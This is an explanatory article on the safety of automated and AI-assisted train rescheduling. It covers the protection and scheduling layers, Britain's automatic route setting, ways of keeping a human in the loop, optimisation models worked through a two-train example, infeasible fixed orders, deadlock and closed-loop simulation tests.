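# Safety of AI in train rescheduling and other real-time transport control

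## Who controls trains, and what the software may decide

Railway traffic control means deciding which train uses which piece of track, in what order and at what time, and giving each train permission to move. The timetable settles most of this in advance. When trains run late, equipment fails or track closes, staff have to reschedule, which means changing the times, order or routes of trains that are already running.

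Signallers and dispatchers share control of trains. A signaller sets routes and signals for the trains in a defined area. A dispatcher decides the order and routes of trains over a larger area, such as a long corridor, and coordinates the signallers there. In Britain, signallers also make many of the dispatcher's decisions. In Germany, different people do the two jobs, and *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes them settling changes mostly by telephone. Software has done some of this work since the late 1980s, at first by setting routes from the timetable and more recently by proposing new plans for a whole area.

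### From a late train to a green signal

Zieger and Richta, who work for DB InfraGO, the company that manages the German rail network, give a small example that shows the whole chain of control. Train 1234 is on time. Train 567, a faster train running three minutes late, is behind it.

Controlling trains requires knowing where they are. Track circuits pass a small current through the rails of each section. A train's wheels divert the current, and the section shows on the signaller's screen as occupied. A power failure has the same effect, so the usual fault makes an empty section show as occupied, which is the safe way to fail. Under Level 2 of the European Train Control System (ETCS), trains report their position by radio to a safety unit called the Radio Block Centre, according to the European Commission's *Subsystems and Constituents of the ERTMS*.

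A traffic management system (TMS) compares these reports with the timetable and forecasts where each train will be. DB InfraGO's assistant often needs to forecast only twenty minutes ahead, because too much changes after that. A single-track line with distant passing places needs a longer forecast. If the forecast puts trains 567 and 1234 on the same piece of track at the same time, they have a conflict. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) says conflicts lead to unplanned braking or stops to preserve safe distances. A conflict therefore means that trains are forecast to lose time, not that they are expected to collide. A train heading for closed track also counts as a conflict.

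The dispatcher can now keep 567 behind the slower train or, as the software recommends here, hold 1234 in the station and let 567 overtake. Such choices exist only where tracks join, part or cross. There is nothing to decide on plain line, as Balfe (2010) points out in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, a doctoral thesis on British signalling.

To carry out the decision, a signaller selects 567's path on the screen, or route-setting software sends the same request. The request goes to the interlocking, the safety system that blocks any combination of routes and signals that could let trains collide. The signal can clear only when every track circuit on the route is free, including a margin beyond the next stop signal, and all the points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) are in the right position.

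The driver of 567 then gets a green or yellow light. ETCS Level 2 can work without lineside signals. According to *Level 2*, a page by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Radio Block Centre sends the train permission to proceed, called a movement authority, and onboard equipment calculates when the driver must brake and can start the braking itself. Software can also drive the train, starting and stopping it while ETCS monitors its speed.

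### Protection and scheduling

The interlocking and automatic train protection are part of a protection layer. Automatic train protection brakes a train that would otherwise exceed its permitted speed or pass the end of its authority to move. The scheduling layer above the protection layer consists of the TMS, route-setting software and any rescheduler (the optimisation program, rule set or trained model that computes a new plan).

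If a dispatcher or a program requests a route across the path of another train, the interlocking blocks the request and a train has to wait. If a driver misses a red signal, automatic train protection brakes the train, provided that both the line and the train are equipped with it. Neither system checks whether the order of trains is a good one. An interlocking will allow a series of moves that are each safe but end in deadlock, where trains block one another and none can move forward. Avoiding deadlock is a scheduling task, but the scheduling layer cannot stop a train whose driver runs past a red signal. Engineers grade how dependable a safety function must be on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SIL).

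American freight railways divide the work in the same way. *Freight Rail Dispatching Technology & Network Management*, a briefing by the Association of American Railroads, describes software that suggests routes and sequences to the dispatcher. It treats Positive Train Control, an onboard system that can stop a train to prevent certain accidents caused by human error, as a separate safety layer.

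The separation is a good argument for letting software make scheduling decisions, but it does not protect against everything. When a track circuit fails, the interlocking blocks every route through the section, and safety depends on the signaller talking each driver through it at very low speed. Track workers also depend on the signaller. A signaller who has agreed to keep trains off a stretch of line puts a reminder on the control screen that stops routes from being set there, and the workers are relying on it being in the right place. Routes that the interlocking allows can also lead to harm. After an accident in January 2013 at Motts Lane level crossing, where the red lights had been showing for long periods, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch made recommendations on the design and checking of route-setting software, among other things (RAIB, *Motts Lane*, 2014).

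### How automatic route setting works

Automatic route setting (ARS) is the British system that sets routes from the timetable and uses rules to decide priority between late trains. In *Automatic route setting requirements specification (TM-SE-7)*, Annis (1981) set out the requirements for a laboratory version at British Rail Research. ARS entered service around 1989 at Liverpool Street in London and by 2010 ran in eleven signalling centres. In 2025, staff could still take *Introduction to Automatic Route Setting*, a 90-minute online course from Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's tracks.

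Balfe could not confirm how ARS reaches its decisions from knowledge within Network Rail alone, and had to take a draft description to the engineers who designed it. According to the version they validated, when a train enters the area, ARS reads its identifier, looks up its timetable and lists the routes it will need. It compares this list with those of other trains to find any that could conflict by following over the same track, meeting head-on or crossing. Every ten seconds it checks whether any train needs a route, aiming to keep two green signals ahead of each. If a train does, ARS compares it with each conflicting train in turn, calculating the weighted delay of sending either one first from train class and priority, current lateness and predicted progress. The train gets its route only if the track is free and sending it first gives the lower weighted delay in every comparison. Otherwise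 it waits for the next check.

Because ARS compares trains in pairs, it never adds up the delay for a complete order of trains. Zieger and Richta object to methods of this general kind because settling two-train conflicts one after another can create new conflicts further on, and because the quality of the result is difficult to measure.

Signallers cannot see what ARS will do next. It carries out each decision immediately, so it has no plan to display, and a route appears on the screen only once ARS has set it. Signallers can query the system, but replies such as "Train is not ARS controlled" are not always very helpful.

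Signallers can keep ARS out by setting a route before it does, taking a single train out of its control, or disabling it in part or all of the area. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports that signallers rarely turn ARS off entirely, and generally only in extreme disruption, but that they commonly step in to force or block a decision, often using reminders. A reminder on a signal stops ARS from setting any route to or from it, so signallers routinely use this safety device to restrict what ARS does. An operator constraint is any decision of this sort that the software must respect.

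A train without a complete timetable in the database stays outside ARS and appears in pink. The signaller can assign it a preset pattern of routes, but ARS then gives it priority over all other traffic. This is awkward because most such trains carry freight.

People in the industry disagree about how capable these systems are. *Meanwhile, should we rename ARS?*, a Modern Railways column from about 2018, reports that a past president of the signal engineers' institution wrote in 2013 that British systems contained little real "intelligence", and that engineers who had worked on ARS replied vigorously. DeltaRail, which took over its development, advertised ARS as able to handle severely disrupted services. Balfe's evidence goes against this claim, because ARS lacks information that signallers get by telephone and in practice copes badly with failures and closed track.

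### Four functions and the Rail Automation Model

ARS automates some parts of the signaller's job far more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes such differences by splitting a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, meaning how much of it the machine does.

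In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson adapted the idea to signalling as the Rail Automation Model, which rates the automation of each function on five levels from "none" to "full". They used the model to design an experiment with working signallers, and placed three ways of working on it. In manual signalling, the signaller selects every route. With fixed automatic routes, the signaller sets up a path once, and the equipment sends each arriving train along it until the signaller cancels the path. The third, ARS, works from the timetable as described above.

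| Function | Manual signalling | Fixed automatic routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the screen shows where trains are and which they are | High | High |
| Analysing it | None | Detects that a train has arrived, nothing more | Compares positions and delays of trains |
| Deciding | Low: the interlocking rules out unsafe routes | Low | Much higher: ranks competing trains |
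| Acting | Low: the signaller selects each route, and motors move the points | Medium: sets routes that need no decision | Sets almost all routes |

Another version in Balfe's thesis compares generations of equipment and rates ARS lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, a control centre with ARS gets 3 for acquiring information, 2 for analysing it, 4 for deciding and 3 for acting. The score for acting is no higher than for the push-button panels of the 1950s, because the thesis counts calls to drivers, station staff and other signallers as actions, and people still make those calls. Analysis scores low because ARS deals with conflicts only as they occur. Balfe doubts that it is appropriate to automate decisions so heavily with so little forecasting and feedback to support this.

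### Where the person stands

The model describes the machine's share of the work but does not specify what the person does about a decision the software has reached. Railways and researchers answer that question in four different ways.

DB InfraGO's assistant needs approval for each proposal. The proposal appears in a separate window, and the dispatcher has to find the trains on the main screen, judge the proposal and telephone the signaller. Zieger and Richta concede that recommendations go unused with this arrangement, especially when there are many conflicts and staff are under stress. They want to build the assistant into the main control system, so that the dispatcher and signaller can each accept or reject a proposal with a click and speak only if they disagree. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025)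 describes an electricity-grid tool that gives operators evidence for and against several options, rather than a single proposal to accept or reject.

Under a veto arrangement, the software announces an action and carries it out when a countdown ends, unless the operator objects. Human-factors researchers call this management by exception. They call it management by consent when the operator must approve each step. If the operator is too busy to answer, the software goes ahead under management by exception but takes no action under management by consent. Balfe cites a study of aircraft pilots who strongly preferred management by consent, except when their workload was high.

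ARS runs in a closed loop, which means that the software carries out its plan without a countdown or a person approving each step, while the signaller supervises. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* assumes a closed loop for newer reschedulers as well, in which a Real-Time Traffic Plan lists train routes and passing orders and controls the traffic. Supervision can be hard when software makes many small changes at once. Automatic train regulation does this on the London Underground to even out the gaps between trains, and Modern Railways quotes the Underground engineer Ivan Curties saying that the changes are "almost impossible for a human operator to understand".

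A person can also revise the plan while the machine executes it. Modern Railways described this arrangement for Three Bridges, the control centre for Thameslink trains through London. Controllers would revise the timetable in the TMS, and a simple route-setting program would run each new version. But no revision could take effect within the next five minutes, and a train from Elephant & Castle reaches Blackfriars Junction in three. If that train stood too long at the platform, the TMS would detect the delay too late to send a new order. The signaller would have to notice it and give priority by hand to a train from London Bridge. At Swindon, the supplier Resonate had instead paired its TMS with an improved ARS that could correct small inconsistencies in the plan.

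A control centre does not have to keep to one mode of interaction between operator and software. In the design by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the system itself chooses the mode, anticipates events and learns from the operator.

### Where AI comes in

Most of the AI in this field is in the rescheduler, and much of it is mathematical optimisation. DB InfraGO's program searches for the paths, speeds and train orders that give the smallest total delay at customer stops, weighted by train priority. This weighted total is its objective function, the number a rescheduler minimises or maximises. The search ends after 60 seconds, and the program uses the result only if it is provably within 10 per cent of the best possible.

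A trained model has a minor part in this. It has learned from past traffic situations and their solutions to predict speed profiles, which the optimiser uses as hints about where to search. The optimiser can depart from these hints, so a poor prediction slows the search but cannot make a bad plan look good. Zieger and Richta decided against letting a trained model choose the plan outright, for reasons unrelated to collisions. It is hard to explain why such a model arrived at a solution or to prove that the solution is the best one, and DB InfraGO must not discriminate between train companies.

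Other groups want trained models to do more. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note growing interest in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many software agents learn by trial and reward, including work in simulators such as Flatland. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026), a report by the EU's rail research body, Europe's Rail, on demonstrations in Borlänge, Sweden, that May, presents language models, the technology behind chatbots, as interfaces that make traffic management software easier to use. Several optimisation and machine-learning tools shown there could carry out corrective actions as well as propose them.

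## Rescheduling as a mathematical problem

A rescheduler works on a model of the railway made up of times, sections of track and choices about which train goes first. With only two trains, the model can be solved by hand. The solution shows how much delay a dispatcher's decision causes and how much a plan depends on forecasts that may be wrong by a few minutes.

### Events, running times and either-or choices

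The model breaks a train's journey into events, each the moment when the train enters a section of track. *DISPLIB* (Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard version so that researchers can test their programs on the same problems. Each step of a journey has a minimum duration, an earliest start and sometimes a latest start. It also reserves one or more sections for that train alone until the train has moved on and a further "release time" has passed. Where a train could take several paths, the rescheduler chooses the path as well as the times.

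Rules about a single train are easy to satisfy. The difficulty comes from pairs of trains that need the same section. Suppose two trains approach a stretch of single track that can hold only one of them, with 1 minute needed between trains. Train A is ready at minute 0 and takes 4 minutes to run through. Train B is ready at minute 1 and takes 9. Let x be the minute when A enters and y the minute when B enters. Then x ≥ 0, y ≥ 1, and

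y ≥ x + 5 or x ≥ y + 10.

The left half puts A first, so B must wait for A's 4 minutes of running and the 1 minute of separation. The right half puts B first. Every plan must satisfy one half or the other.

Pacciarelli and Mascis (2002) introduced the alternative graph, a way of drawing such problems. They were studying factories with no storage between machines, where a job blocks its machine until it can move on, just as a train blocks its section of track. Each event is a point, and an arrow from one event to another is labelled with the minimum time between them. A choice of which train goes first becomes a pair of arrows, one for each order. Choosing one arrow resolves the conflict and automatically rejects the other arrow, as Boltayev, Rakhmonov and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Integrated Mathematical Model for Ensuring Train Traffic Safety*.

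Once the rescheduler has chosen an arrow from every pair, it can calculate the earliest time for each event, which is the length of the longest path of arrows leading to it. If A goes first, one path to B's entry has length 1 (B's own ready time) and the other has length 5 (waiting for A), so B enters at minute 5.

The alternative graph became the basis of ROMA (railway traffic optimisation by means of alternative graphs), a traffic management system. According to *Reordering and Local Rerouting Strategies to Manage Train Traffic in Real Time*, ROMA finds the best order of trains for a given set of routes, then tries rerouting some trains, and repeats the two steps.

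### The objective function

Both orders in the example are possible, so the rescheduler needs a way to compare them. The usual objective function is total weighted delay:

minimise Σ wᵢ · max(0, tᵢ − sᵢ),

where tᵢ is the time train i reaches its destination in the plan, sᵢ is its scheduled time and wᵢ is its weight. The "max" means that an early train earns nothing to set against a late one.

In this example, the destination is the end of the single track, and both trains would be on time if nothing held them up. A is due out at minute 4 and B at minute 10. If A goes first, it is on time and B leaves at minute 14, so the total delay is 4 minutes. If B goes first, it is on time, but A cannot enter until minute 11 and leaves at minute 15, so the total delay is 11 minutes. If both trains' delays are weighted equally, A should go first.

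The same plans can rank differently under other objectives. Boltayev and colleagues minimise the longest delay instead of the sum of delays, which protects the worst-hit train but ignores smaller delays to many others. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties for cancelling a train or changing its route or platform. In the DISPLIB format, the penalty for delay can be a fixed amount per second, a single fixed amount once the train passes a threshold, or both.

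A threshold can hide differences in delay that matter to passengers. If the objective counts only trains more than 3 minutes late, both orders in the example produce one late train, so a 4-minute delay counts the same as an 11-minute delay and the solver may return either order.

### Searching for the best plan

Two trains that need the same section can go through it in two orders, but ten trains can go through it in more than 3.6 million, and a real area has many sections. Programs therefore need a way to rule out large groups of plans without examining each one.

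A common approach turns the model into an integer program, in which some variables may take only whole values. Let z be 1 if A goes first and 0 if B does, and let M be a large number, say 100. The either-or choice becomes two ordinary inequalities:

y ≥ x + 5 − M(1 − z)

x ≥ y + 10 − Mz.

When z is 1, the first line makes B wait for A. The second line requires only that x be at least y − 90, which any sensible plan satisfies, so it has no effect. When z is 0, the second line makes A wait for B and the first has no effect. Kloster and colleagues consider this "big-M" form the most direct way to write the problem, and it appears to be the most common in recent programs.

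In a method called branch and bound, the solver first allows z to be a fraction. At z = 0.5, both inequalities are so loose that both trains can enter as soon as they are ready, with no delay. Real trains could not do this, but the result gives a lower bound of 0 on the objective value of any real plan. The solver then splits the problem into two branches. With z = 1 the lowest objective value is 4, and with z = 0 it is 11. This raises the lower bound to 4 and proves that A should go first. In a larger problem, the solver can discard a whole branch as soon as the branch's lower bound exceeds the objective value of a plan already found.

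If time runs out before the proof is complete, the solver still has its best plan so far and a lower bound. The distance between them is the optimality gap. Kieu, Nguyen and To (2026), in *An Efficient MaxSAT-DDD Approach for Train Rescheduling via Precedence Propagation*, define it as

(cost of the best plan found − lower bound) / cost of the best plan found × 100 per cent.

In the example, the plan with A first is optimal, but a solver that had found it and still had a lower bound of 0 would report a gap of 100 per cent. A large gap may therefore mean a poor plan or only a weak lower bound. Kieu and colleagues found gaps above 90 per cent on some of their hardest problems, yet on problems where a commercial solver had proved the optimum, their plans were within 5 per cent of it. A control centre that accepts only plans with a small proven gap will never use a bad plan, but it may reject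 good ones.

Train rescheduling is NP-hard, and Kloster and colleagues note that even finding any feasible plan is NP-hard. A method that solved every case in time growing only as a fixed power of the problem's size would lead to similarly fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which none has been found. But NP-hardness concerns all possible cases, and does not determine how long it takes to reschedule a particular timetable in a particular situation.

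A competition gives a better idea of practical difficulty. Kloster and colleagues collected 112 problems, mostly from Norwegian, Swiss and freight railways, the largest with 505 trains. They allowed ten minutes of computing per problem, whereas dispatching typically allows one or two. Fifteen teams took part and 11 finished (DISPLIB, 2025). Only a few found a feasible plan for every problem, and none proved that its plans were optimal for all of them. The winners, Luka Stärk and Carolin Scholl, used a branch-and-bound method whose work can quadruple with each additional conflict, according to Research-Campus Modal (2025). A long timetable with few conflicts may therefore be much easier to solve than a short one with many.

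### What solvers manage in a minute

Researchers disagree about how long a dispatcher can wait for a solution. Kieu and colleagues put the limit at 30 to 60 seconds, while Haque and colleagues allow 180. Within these limits, the best results in 2026 came from methods that use the structure of the problem or leave part of it out.

Kieu and colleagues use MaxSAT, which expresses the problem as true-or-false statements. Some are compulsory, and the plan incurs a penalty for breaking any of the others. Their program starts with only a few candidate times for each event. It solves this rough version, checks for trains that overlap and adds finer times only where needed. They tested it on 72 problems based on Norway's Bergen Line, with up to 30 trains.

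When delay was penalized in steps, the program solved all 72 problems to proven optimality in an average of 23 milliseconds. When every additional unit of delay was penalized, it proved the optimum for only 60 within 120 seconds. One difficult problem took under a tenth of a second with stepped penalties, about eight seconds with delay rounded up to blocks, and more than 120 seconds with continuous delay. The commercial solver Gurobi solved the continuous version in 44 seconds using a big-M formulation. Much of the program's speed therefore depends on a coarser objective. The program also keeps every train on its planned route, and Kieu and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts it to recovery from minor delays.

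Trains must be rerouted when a set of points fails or a platform closes. Haque and colleagues studied both kinds of disruption at a German station with eight platform tracks and about 45 trains an hour at the peak. Their method fixes the routes that a trained model predicts will stay the same, then optimises everything else. On 226 disruptions, they compared it with a simple heuristic that plans trains one at a time and never revisits a decision. The heuristic usually finished in under two seconds but found no plan in ten cases. After 60 seconds, the new method had a plan for every disruption the heuristic could solve, and its plan was at least as good in more than 80 per cent of them.

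Haque and colleagues also ran an integer program for 180 seconds with every route available. Their method found a better plan than the program in 57 per cent of cases and a worse one in 17 per cent. Leaving out routes saves time on average, but sometimes the station needs a route that was left out.

Looking less far ahead also makes the problem smaller. D'Ariano and Pranzo found a long period too hard to solve at once on the Dutch line between Utrecht and Den Bosch, so they split it into intervals and solved those in sequence. This is called a rolling horizon. The term also covers repeated planning in operation, where the rescheduler plans the next two hours, the railway carries out the first few minutes of the plan, and the rescheduler plans again from the trains' new positions.

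If the horizon is too short, the model can leave out delay that a decision causes. Suppose the two-train model stopped counting at minute 10. It would include the 4 minutes that B loses by going second. But if B went first, A would enter at minute 11, after counting had stopped, so sending B first would appear to cause no delay.

AMP, an optimiser from Siemens Mobility and its subsidiary Hacon, combines a rolling horizon with a split between lines and stations. A poster in FP1 MOTIONAL's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a collection from a European rail research project, reports that AMP needs at most 20 seconds to produce a conflict-free plan for the next two hours on highly congested timetables. The demonstration used the Norwegian line between Narvik and Bjørnfjell. Train 42604, due to leave Bjørnfjell at 14:30, was delayed until 15:20, and AMP replanned every train from 15:30 to 17:30.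 The demonstrators then restricted a platform at Katterat station from 15:20 to 17:00. The poster gives no optimality gap, so it shows that AMP is fast but not how good its plans are.

### How new delays, closures and speed limits enter

The rescheduler must update the model each time it runs. A new delay raises the earliest time a train can start its next step. For a train already moving, Kloster and colleagues delete the steps it has completed, make its current section the starting point and subtract the time it has already spent there.

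A temporary speed limit increases the minimum running time through a section. Suppose a limit in the example doubles A's running time to 8 minutes but doesn't affect B, a slow train. If A goes first, it leaves 4 minutes late and B leaves 8 minutes late. If B goes first, A leaves 15 minutes late. A should still go first, but this order now saves 3 minutes of total delay instead of 7.

Haque and colleagues model a track closure by removing the closed section, and every route through it, from the station model while it is closed. *Graph Learning-Assisted Logic-Based Benders Decomposition for Distributionally Robust In-Station Train Rescheduling* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses another either-or rule, under which a train enters the section before the closure starts or after it ends. Both methods need a reopening time, which is often a guess.

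Operator constraints can be added to the same model. If a dispatcher decides that B goes first, the software sets z to 0 and solves for the remaining variables. If the dispatcher blocks a platform, the software removes the routes that use it. Neither change requires a new algorithm, and the model does not have to include the dispatcher's reason.

### The price of a priority, a fixed order or a forecast error

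The dispatcher's decision to fix B first in the example raises total delay by 7 minutes, from 4 to 11. The table shows how these figures change when other parts of the problem change. Unless stated otherwise, the trains have equal weight, and delay is in minutes beyond the original times.

| Situation | Cost, A first | Cost, B first | Cheaper order | Price of fixing B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
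| As first forecast | 4 | 11 | A | 7 |
| B's delay weighted 3 | 12 | 11 | B | 0 |
| A arrives 3 minutes late | 10 | 11 | A | 1 |
| A arrives 5 minutes late | 14 | 11 | B | 0 |
| Speed limit: A takes 8 minutes | 12 | 15 | A | 3 |
| Section closed from minute 14 to 34 | 4 | 34 | A | 30 |

If B's delay has weight w, the total weighted delay is 4w when A goes first and 11 when B goes first. B should therefore go first once w exceeds 11/4, or 2.75. A dispatcher who insists on sending B first is acting as if a minute of B's delay mattered more than 2.75 minutes of A's. That may be reasonable if B is full and A is nearly empty. The 7 extra minutes are calculated with the rescheduler's own weights, so they do not prove that the dispatcher is wrong.

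A forecast error of only a minute or two can reverse the best order. If A arrives s minutes late and still goes first, A loses s minutes and B loses s + 4, for a total of 2s + 4. If B goes first, A cannot enter before minute 11 anyway, so the total stays at 11 unless A is later than that. B should therefore go first when 2s + 4 exceeds 11, which means when A is more than 3.5 minutes late.

The delay added by a fixed order therefore changes after the dispatcher has set the order. Requiring B to go first adds 7 minutes under the initial forecast, but none if A is 5 minutes late. Requiring A to go first adds none under the initial forecast, but would add 13 minutes if A were 10 minutes late. A constraint left in the system after the reason for it has gone can come to add a lot of delay, even if nobody changes it.

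In the last row of the table, the track closes at minute 14. With A first, B leaves the section just as it closes. With B first, A would still be on the section at minute 14, so it has to wait for the track to reopen at minute 34. One additional minute of running time therefore makes A wait 34 minutes instead of 11. The dispatcher who required B to go first may not have known about the closure, and the extra delay only becomes visible if the software calculates the plan both with and without that constraint.

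### Why plans keep changing

A rescheduler that always returns the plan with the least delay can change its answer whenever the forecast changes. Suppose train A is forecast to be 3, then 4, then 3 minutes late. Sending A first causes 10, 12 and then 10 minutes of total delay, while sending B first always causes 11. The best order changes from A first to B first and back, and each change saves only a minute.

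Those calculations assume that either train can still go first without extra delay, but time already spent waiting cannot be recovered. Suppose that at minute 1, A is forecast to be 3 minutes late, so B is held. At minute 3, the forecast changes to 5 minutes late. If B enters now, it is 2 minutes late and A has to wait until minute 13, for a total delay of 15 minutes. If B is still held, the total is 14 minutes. Letting B go at minute 1 would have kept the total to 11 minutes, but that is no longer possible. A system that reacts to the new forecast without counting the time already lost would send B and add a minute to the total delay.

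Changes also create work for signallers, who have to absorb the new order, and for station staff, who may have to redirect passengers. The objective function leaves this work out unless someone adds it. One remedy is to penalise changes to the previous plan. With a penalty of 2 minutes in the example, the rescheduler would change from A first to B first only when A was more than 4.5 minutes late, and would change back only when A was less than 2.5 minutes late. Small movements in the forecast would no longer change the order. The penalty has to apply to changes from the last plan issued. Haque and colleagues penalise deviations from the timetable, but two successive plans can both be close to the timetable and still differ from each other.

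Another remedy is to freeze part of the plan. Li and colleagues fix the route and start time of any train that has already set off, but let later trains change. A longer freeze makes the plan steadier but leaves more errors uncorrected. This was the problem at Three Bridges, where no revision could take effect within five minutes.

Recomputing less often also has a drawback, especially when nobody knows when a blocked track will reopen. Li and colleagues model a five-track station where dispatchers receive reports on the stage that repair work has reached, though these may be late or wrong. Each report changes the probabilities of different reopening times, and therefore the ranking of plans. Holding a train for its usual route makes sense if the track will open in five minutes, but not if it will take forty. The program considers all probabilities within a set distance of its estimate and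 chooses the plan with the lowest expected delay in the worst case. On six test cases, using the repair reports reduced average delay by about 22 per cent.

The same program cannot use information before it arrives. If two possible futures look identical until minute 10, the plan must contain the same decisions for both until then. This makes for a fairer comparison than testing a plan as if the reopening time had been known from the start. It also suggests that, in operation, a report that the repair has entered its final stage is a good reason to replan, while a small change in a train's forecast arrival usually is not.

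### Orders that leave no plan

Some operator constraints are impossible to satisfy. In the earlier example, where the section is closed from minute 14 to 34, suppose A's driver must start through it by minute 20 to finish within permitted hours. A can meet this limit if it goes first. But if the dispatcher has fixed B first, A cannot clear the section before the closure, and waiting until it ends would break the driver's limit. No plan can then satisfy the fixed order, the closure and the driver's limit together, although each could be met on its own.

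It is hard to check in advance whether a partial schedule, meaning a set of fixed orders, can be extended to a complete one. *An iterated greedy metaheuristic* cites a proof by Pacciarelli and Mascis that this problem is NP-complete when jobs cannot swap places, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method exists when jobs can swap, but two trains facing each other on one track cannot.

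The station study by Haque and colleagues used a trained model to fix routes, which has the same mathematical effect as a dispatcher fixing them. The fixed routes left no feasible plan in 77 of the 226 disruptions. The number of mistaken fixings was a poor predictor of infeasibility. A single mistake made the problem infeasible in 27 of 47 cases, while seven or more did so in only 13 of 48. Infeasibility depended on which routes the model had fixed, and three routes accounted for 80 per cent of the releases needed to restore a plan.

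Repair was usually possible with few changes. A search across all the fixings for the smallest set to release found sets of fewer than three on average. Resolving one local contradiction at a time released about 20 fixings, and identifying the contradictions took most of the computing time.

Haque and colleagues could release these fixings freely because they were only predictions. A dispatcher, however, may have fixed the order of trains after a telephone call about one with failing brakes. If the software drops that order to make the problem solvable, it discards the model's only record of the call. It would be safer for the software to show the dispatcher a small set of constraints that cannot all hold, and let them choose which one to drop.

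Fixed orders can also produce deadlock. Suppose two single-track sections meet with no passing place between them. Train A is travelling from section 1 to section 2, and train B from section 2 to section 1. A dispatcher, or two working separately, decides that A will use section 1 before B and that B will use section 2 before A. A then cannot leave section 1 until B has left section 2, and B cannot leave section 2 until A has left section 1. In the alternative graph, the chosen arrows form a loop, so each event in the loop would have to happen before itself.

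A carelessly written model can miss the loop. Kloster and colleagues describe two trains that each need 10 minutes for their first section, with release times of zero. At minute 10, each train moves into the section the other has just left. This satisfies every pairwise rule, but the trains would have to pass through each other. Kloster and colleagues prevent this "swapping" by giving each step a whole number that must increase along every chosen order. A loop would require a number to be greater than itself, so the solver rejects it.

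Deadlock can become inevitable long before any train stops. In *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction*, Luteberget (2021) calls trains "bound for deadlock" when no sequence of forward moves can take them all to their destinations. The paper's example is a line with four two-track stations joined by single track. Two long trains approach each other from opposite ends, and neither fits in a station track to let the other pass. The interlocking allows each move, so both trains can keep going for some time, but they will eventually meet and someone will have to push or pull a train backwards.

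According to Luteberget, deadlock is very rare in Europe, where most trains are short, and is a more pressing concern on North American freight lines. It depends only on the trains' lengths, positions and routes, not their speeds, so a separate program can check for it without solving the full timetable. Because the traffic changes every few seconds or minutes, Luteberget argues that such a check is useful in operation only if it typically finishes within a set limit of between 10 seconds and a minute. The check matters most when the rescheduler uses a heuristic, because heuristics cannot in general guarantee a plan free of deadlock. It could also test a dispatcher's proposed order before anyone sets a route.

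### What "conflict-free" guarantees

In rescheduling, a conflict-free plan is one whose times and routes satisfy every separation rule in the model, given the data supplied. A separate program can verify this, but the guarantee does not cover anything missing from the model or any errors in the data.

Suppose A goes first in the example but takes 7 minutes instead of 4 because the rails are wet. The plan still has B entering at minute 5, but B has to wait at a red signal until minute 8. A conflict occurs even though the plan had none. The interlocking keeps the trains apart, and the error delays each train by 3 more minutes.

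Some models deliberately leave out detail. Kloster and colleagues allow zero release times because some railways plan that way. For example, one train reaches a station at 12:00, and another leaves at 12:00 on the single track the first has just cleared. This would be physically possible only if both trains had no length. Such a plan may be good enough for choosing the order of trains, but trains could not follow it to the second.

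Planners can make the guarantee cover more possibilities. In the Netherlands, ProRail and Delft University of Technology built a program that checks a plan against several ways of driving each train, including running as fast as possible and coasting to save energy. According to FP1 MOTIONAL, it narrows the permitted arrival times where two trains might otherwise overlap, or returns the conflict to the traffic management system. The plan can then remain workable despite ordinary differences in driving. Boltayev and colleagues add the states of routes and signals to the alternative graph, so that a plan also has to follow signalling rules.

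Both additions still rely on reported conditions. If staff have closed a platform and nobody has entered the closure, the rescheduler can produce a plan that passes every check but sends a train there. Whether the train gets a green signal then depends on the interlocking and on the signaller, who may be the only person to have placed a reminder on that track.

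## Tests in simulation without human operators

Researchers test how well a rescheduler's plans work when trains deviate from them by connecting the rescheduler to a traffic simulator, which replaces the real railway. The simulator moves the trains and sends their positions to the rescheduler, which computes a plan. The simulator follows the plan for a few minutes, and then the cycle repeats. No human operator approves, changes or ignores the plans.

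*A Closed-Loop Real-Time Traffic Control Framework in a Realistic Railway Environment* describes an early test of this kind, which linked the ROMA system to EGTRAIN, a detailed simulator. Few railways used systems like ROMA, so researchers knew little about how they affected real operations.

### Optimisation in a closed loop

SNCF, the French national railway, and Gustave Eiffel University tested an optimiser designed for dense traffic. It can change local routes as well as times, and it exchanges data with OpenTrack, a commercial simulator. According to FP1 MOTIONAL, it reduced delay by 50 to 60 per cent on average in two complex case studies, compared with following the original plan.

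The percentage depends heavily on that comparison. Applying the original plan appears to mean keeping the planned routes and order even when a train is late, so a punctual train may have to wait for a late one. A dispatcher would often change the order. The result shows that rescheduling helps a great deal in dense traffic, but not how much better the optimiser would do than a good dispatcher.

The researchers also tested the optimiser with several kinds of imprecise data, using three hours of traffic at Paris Saint-Lazare, a station with 27 platforms and about 100 trains an hour. The improvement remained large. According to *Analysis of the robustness of real-time railway traffic management optimization*, earlier studies had almost always ignored control centres' imperfect knowledge of the traffic.

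*Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* describes a simulation of a busy part of the network in Lombardy, Italy, between Segrate and Ospitaletto. The researchers compressed the timetable so that 93 trains entered within three hours, then created 35 scenarios with random entry delays based on historical records. Each train has a software agent that identifies which other trains it could conflict with in the next 15 minutes and computes up to two plans covering its own train and those trains. The agents exchange plans until they settle on a compatible set, which the control centre merges into a single plan. The process repeats every five minutes.

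| Method compared with the self-organising trains | Total delay with self-organising trains |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 28% lower |
| Central optimiser, 3 minutes per plan | 4% lower |
| Central optimiser limited to six promising routes per train, 3 minutes per plan | 2% lower |
| Central optimiser, 1 hour per plan | Very slightly higher |

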